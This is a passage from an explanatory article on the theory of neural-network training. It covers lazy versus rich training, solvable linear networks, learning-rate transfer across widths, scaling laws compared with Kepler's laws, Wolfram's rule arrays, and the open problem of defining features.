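Infinite width helps because nobody can follow every artificial neuron in a large network. As a layer gets wider, theorists can ignore individual neurons and describe the population by how many have weights of each size. This approach has revealed two very different kinds of training, which theorists call lazy and rich. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, training was lazy. The loss fell, but the weights barely moved because tiny changes in them were enough to correct the output. When they multiplied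 the output by 0.1, training was rich, and the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons.

Many theorists believe that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, an idea that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. The hypothesis would be false if a finite network had some general advantage that nobody could get any other way. If it is true, an artificial neuron is more like a grid point in a weather model than like an atom. The grid is part of the forecasters' calculation, not part of the atmosphere, and they can make it finer to get a better forecast.

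One of the aggregate laws concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For a single parameter w with loss hw²/2, the sharpness is h, and each training step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size. If η is 0.1 and h is 19, the factor is −0.9, so w jumps across the minimum at each step but lands closer to it each time. If h is 21, the factor is −1.1 and the jumps grow. The boundary between shrinking and growing jumps is h = 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

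When researchers train ordinary networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about this boundary, 2/η, and then hovers there while training continues. It stops rising because the jumps, as they grow, push the network towards flatter regions of the loss. Theorists don't yet have a quantitative explanation, for realistic networks, of why it rises to begin with.

The evidence for recurring behaviour is suggestive but harder to interpret. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures if they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. Simon and colleagues caution that the second result depends crucially on how one measures similarity. This result also concerns whole representations, so it does not show that the networks share a set of features.

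The researchers set seven requirements for the finished theory, none of which calls for a fundamental unit of intelligence. The most demanding is that the theory be fundamental, which means that any assumption about a network's weights or performance must eventually follow from the rules of training. Scaling laws don't meet this requirement yet, because researchers fit them to measurements. The theory should also make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check, and cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together. The researchers don't want it to describe everything, and compare a theory with no omissions to a map as large as the world. It should also be humble, with clear limits on where it applies. The remaining requirements are that it be mathematical, intuitive and useful.

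### A network that can be solved

A linear network is one whose neurons only multiply and add. The model y = w₁w₂x, which also served to illustrate the learning coefficient, is the smallest with two layers. Let s = w₁w₂ be the strength of the link from input to output, and let s* be the correct strength. With suitably scaled inputs the loss is (s* − s)²/2. If the training steps are very small, the weights change at the rates

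$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s^* - s), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s^* - s)$$

where t is training time. Both w₁² and w₂² therefore grow at the same rate, 2s(s* − s), so the difference between them never changes. Simon and colleagues describe such conserved quantities as a consequence of symmetry, like the conservation laws of physics. The symmetry here is the trade-off between w₁ and w₂ that also lowered the model's learning coefficient.

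If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and each square is equal to s. The strength then follows a single equation:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(s^* - s)$$

Learning is slow at first because each weight acts through the other, and while both are tiny, changing one has little effect on the output. As s grows, learning speeds up, and it slows down again as s approaches s*. If s starts at s₀, it reaches half its final value at

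$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s^*}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s^*}{s_0} - 1\right)$$

If both patterns start at 0.001, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 3 at t = 1.33 and half of one of strength 1 at t = 3.45. The table shows the share of each pattern learned at successive times.

| Time | Pattern of strength 3 | Pattern of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 29% |
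| 4 | Over 99% | 75% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 96% |

The network has almost finished learning the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one. The second layer causes this order. With one layer, the equation would be ds/dt = s* − s, and both patterns would be half learned at about t = 0.69.

The two columns could come from a single network with many inputs and outputs. In a 2014 paper, Andrew Saxe and others showed that, for suitable starting weights and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the training of a linear network splits into separate equations of this kind, one for each independent pattern in the relation between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition finds these patterns by writing a table of numbers as a sum of simple tables, each with its own strength.

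Suppose a network has to learn facts about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. The canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. If we write these facts as a table of ones and zeros, the strongest pattern is what the four have in common, with a strength of 2.65. The next, with a strength of 1.73, separates animals from plants. Two patterns of strength 1 separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. If every pattern starts at the same small strength in the network, the network has half learned the common pattern at t = 1.49, the difference between animals and plants at t = 2.15, and the two finer distinctions at t = 3.45.

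The natural unit in this theory is a pattern in the data rather than a part of the network. We can calculate all four patterns from the table of facts before building a network. In general, no single weight or neuron contains the distinction between animals and plants, because each weight can contribute to every pattern. Each pattern can also appear quite abruptly during training, as a quantum is supposed to, even though every weight changes smoothly.

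These patterns do better than quanta or latents on some of the four tests. We can count them, and they add up to the network's complete output. But they don't recur across datasets the way oxygen recurs across compounds, because adding a penguin to the table would change the patterns. The two patterns of strength 1 also aren't unique, since a pair of mixtures of them would describe the table equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues created the same ambiguity when they placed twenty artificial features in a plane.

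Linear networks are also far simpler than the networks people use, because they can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, however many layers they have. Simon and colleagues point out that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions first, so the example is a useful guide to what to look for. Theorists have solved some special cases that are nonlinear in both the data and the parameters, but they have no general method for such cases.

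### Carrying the learning rate from small models to large ones

The programme's best practical result concerns the learning rate, another name for the step size η. Training wastes computing time if the rate is too low and can fail if it is too high. Engineers usually find a good value by trying several, but the largest models are too expensive to train several times. With the usual way of setting up a network, the best value falls as the network gets wider, so engineers can't copy it from a small model either.

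The starting weights and the learning rate need different corrections for width because they affect a neuron's sum differently as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, each about 1 in size, and a training step changes every weight by 0.001. If the changes all push the sum the same way, it changes by 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same step would change the sum by 10, so the wider network needs a step a tenth as large. The contributions of random starting weights partly cancel, so ten times as many inputs make the sum only about three times as large.

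Greg Yang and others worked out these corrections systematically, as Simon and colleagues recount. They write the learning rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot (\text{width})^{c}$$

and ask which exponents keep training both stable and effective as the width goes to infinity. All the workable choices lead to one of two outcomes. In one, the network's internal representations stay frozen during training, and in the other they change. Since most tasks require them to change, the analysis favours a particular set of exponents, which the researchers call the Maximal Update Parameterization.

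They tested it on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, by training versions of different widths on Wikipedia text. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider, but with the new exponents it stayed almost constant. Engineers can therefore tune η₀ on a small model and use the same value for a large one.

Simon and colleagues compare this kind of work with the Reynolds number, which combines a pipe's diameter with the speed, density and viscosity of the fluid in it. An engineer can use the number to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent without calculating the fluid's path. If the diameter doubles and the speed halves, the number stays the same, and so does the prediction. Similarly, someone can transfer a learning rate without knowing what features the network will learn.

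Engineers can use the method to transfer a good learning rate, but they still have to find η₀ by trial and error. The theory describes what happens as width goes to infinity, whereas the widths of real models are much smaller than their datasets, so the method works in practice only if the best settings stop changing at fairly modest widths. Researchers have evidence that a few aggregate properties of the network settle quickly and largely determine the best settings, but this is not yet a full explanation. They have extended the method to depth and are still working on other ways of enlarging a model, such as adding specialised subnetworks.

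A similar rule covers the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. If an engineer doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and takes half as many steps, training follows nearly the same path. Two steps of size η on gradients g₁ and g₂ move the parameters by η(g₁ + g₂). One step of size 2η on the average gradient, (g₁ + g₂)/2, moves them by the same amount, provided the gradient changes little between the two small steps. For optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, theorists instead recommend multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size increases.

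### Kepler's stage

Alexander Atanasov, a Harvard physicist and another of the fourteen researchers, has compared scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion. In Europa Press' *Investigadores de Harvard tratan de desentrañar la caja negra de las IA*, he points out that Newton's discovery of the law of gravity began with a scaling law relating the planets' orbital periods to the sizes of their orbits. The article, which describes his work with Cengiz Pehlevan and others, suggests that deep learning may still be at Kepler's stage, with empirical laws such as the scaling laws but no equivalent of gravity to explain them.

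Kepler found that a planet's period is proportional to the size of its orbit raised to the power 3/2. Jupiter's orbit is 5.2 times as large as the Earth's, so it should take 5.2^1.5, or 11.9, years to go round the Sun, and it does. Kepler published this law in 1619 without a correct account of its cause. Newton later showed that the exponent follows from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The measured exponent is strong evidence for this force law, because the exponent for circular orbits would be 1 if gravity were inversely proportional to distance, and 2 if it were inversely proportional to the cube of the distance.

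The comparison is encouraging for learning mechanics, since Newton explained the planets' motion without finding what they were made of. But the exponents of neural scaling laws have so far been much less informative than Kepler's exponent of 3/2. Theories based on discrete skills, the geometry of data and superposition can all produce power laws, and Simon and colleagues note that the measured exponents don't look like simple fractions. The exponents also vary with the data, whereas Kepler's holds for every planet and for the moons of Jupiter. Deep learning may be at Kepler's stage, but its regularities may also have no single underlying law.

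### Training grids of simple rules

Wolfram's experiments give the best reason to doubt that such a theory will explain how trained systems work. He set out to simplify neural networks until he could see everything that happens inside them. He first limited each neuron to two inputs, and the network could still learn. He then built systems he calls rule arrays, which replace the continuous weights with a choice between two rules.

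A rule array is a grid of black and white cells. The top row is the input, and the colours in each later row depend on the row above. In one version, each position uses one of two rules, And or Xor. And makes a cell black only if both neighbouring cells above it are black, while Xor makes it black if exactly one of them is. When both are black, changing the rule from And to Xor turns the cell white, which can affect many cells further down. The choice of rule at each position plays the role of a weight.

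Wolfram trained these arrays without gradients. At each step he changed the rule at one random position, ran the array again, and kept the change unless it made the result worse. In one task, a pattern starting from a single black cell had to die out after exactly 30 steps. One run took 1,705 changes, 780 of which contributed to the final array. Other arrays learned logical functions, and after 50,000 changes some learned to approximate a numerical function that has sudden jumps. He also tried always making the most helpful single change. On the numerical function, this method usually got stuck, while random changes succeeded.

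When he looked inside the trained arrays, he usually found no mechanism he could identify. Different runs reached the same goal with different patterns, and most looked as though they just happened to work. For a similar task with a target of 50 steps, he could see a simple solution that needed the second rule at only one carefully chosen position, but random changes normally missed it. For some logical functions, he also built arrays whose calculations can be followed, but they were considerably larger than the trained ones.

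He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is which stones were there. In his view, even very simple programs produce an enormous variety of complicated behaviour, and training picks out some that happens to fit the goal. Much of this behaviour, he thinks, is computationally irreducible, meaning there is no shortcut to working out the outcome. He therefore expects general statements about how easily training finds a solution, but no general account of how the solutions work. He also thinks that forcing a system to be understandable would take away much of its power.

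The experiments show that successful training does not guarantee an intelligible result, which should caution anyone looking for units inside networks. They are weaker evidence that trained systems are irreducible, because Wolfram infers irreducibility largely from how complicated the systems look. A message in a simple cipher also looks meaningless until someone finds the key. Researchers have found intelligible mechanisms in some trained networks, such as the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues rebuilt by hand. Surviving for exactly 30 steps is also an arbitrary goal, so there is no reason to expect an elegant way of reaching it. Photographs and texts contain regularities that may lead a network to more orderly solutions. However, logical functions are not arbitrary in this way, and the arrays that learned them were also messy.

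### Averages over unpredictable details

Even if Wolfram is right about the details, averages can still follow laws. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody could predict the path of any one for long. But the molecules' average kinetic energy typically fluctuates by less than one part in ten billion, and the gas obeys simple laws of pressure and temperature. Simon and colleagues don't address Wolfram's argument in their replies to sceptics, but they observe that the quantities in deep learning that follow laws most closely are usually averages over many weights or examples.

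A small linear model shows how this can happen in learning. Suppose the correct weights for 200 inputs are all 1, and the model has only 100 examples, with random inputs and no noise. As in the double descent example, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. A typical weight is then 0.5, give or take 0.5, and which weights are high or low depends on which examples were drawn. But the average of all 200 weights is usually within about 0.05 of 0.5. With unlimited data, a suitable penalty on large weights would also reduce the weights from 1 to 0.5. One number, the strength of that penalty, can therefore describe how having only 100 random examples affects the weights on average.

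Atanasov, Pehlevan and Jacob Zavatone-Veth found a more general effect of this kind in a simplified network. According to Spektrum's *ChatGPT, Claude und Co*, they showed that random fluctuations in the training data combine into a few parameters that describe the whole system. The fluctuations also keep the model from fitting irrelevant details. The physicists borrowed the mathematics from renormalisation, which explains why materials with billions of atoms can behave simply on a large scale. They solved a much simpler model than a large language model and suggest that the same theory might apply to large ones, so the article's headline overstates the result when it announces that the riddle of AI language models has been solved.

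Ganguli suggests judging such results by the physicist Richard Feynman's standard that we understand a system if we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Engineers, for example, can often say roughly what a fluid will do without computing its flow in full. The linear network meets this standard, since we can tell from the strengths of its patterns which ones it will learn first. For complex AI systems, Ganguli proposes a hierarchy of approximations, some simple and rough, others detailed and accurate. Understanding would include knowing which parts of a network matter for which aspects of its behaviour.

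Wolfram anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that aggregates such as the loss follow smooth curves in large machine-learning systems, and he expects regularities to be more obvious in systems with many components, as they are in gases. But he doubts whether we can learn anything from these curves about how the system processes information. He compares them to an EEG, a recording of the brain's overall electrical activity. A doctor can use an EEG to tell whether a patient is asleep, but not what language the patient speaks.

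A serious limitation of aggregate laws is that they don't identify the particular computation a system performs. Engineers use thermodynamics to keep a computer chip cool, but they can't tell from its temperature whether it is running a chess program or a spreadsheet. Similarly, two language models could have the same average loss although one is better at law and the other at chemistry. An aggregate law is enough to predict how much a larger model will reduce the loss, but explaining why a model gave a patient dangerous advice requires an account of the computation that produced the advice.

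Simon and colleagues admit that most large-scale statistics of neural networks follow no simple law, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. The successes they list are therefore a selection from many possible measurements. This doesn't count against the laws that hold up in new experiments, but it makes the number of such laws a poor guide to how much of deep learning the theory will eventually cover.

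### Features still lack a definition

Simon and colleagues don't expect learning mechanics to answer questions about meaning by itself. They note that nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats from the pixels of a photograph, so they assign such questions to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. They also mention a third level, comparable to psychology, that covers a model's abilities, personality and goals.

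The two lower levels are supposed to help each other. Interpretability researchers discover mechanisms in trained networks, and theorists try to explain how training produced them. Some have already done this for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in a text. Simon and colleagues hope learning mechanics can do for interpretability what evolution does for biology. Biologists explain an organ partly by how it evolved, and researchers could explain a circuit partly by how it formed during training.

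Theorists could also test the assumptions behind the search for features. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a feature is a direction in the activations, that it occupies particular parts of the network, that it matters for only a few inputs, and that complicated features are built from simpler ones. A theory could specify when each assumption should hold, which would help explain why sparse autoencoders give unstable results.

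But the theorists would need to know what a feature is. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition among their ten open problems, and researchers disagree even on what "feature learning" means. They all accept that it requires, at minimum, that the network's activations for a given input change during training. This criterion distinguishes rich training from lazy training, but it doesn't identify any individual feature. A network whose activations change could be learning to recognise wheels or developing something like the unintelligible patterns in a rule array.

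The linear network suggests how a definition of "feature" might arise. Its patterns are the parts of the problem that training learns independently of one another, so nobody had to decide in advance what would count as a pattern. If theorists could find similar parts in nonlinear networks, they might have a definition that doesn't depend on the size of a dictionary or on anyone's ability to describe the result. They don't yet know whether such parts exist. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to be able to solve all ten problems in the next decade, but defining "feature" seems to require a general solution for nonlinear networks, which is another of the ten.
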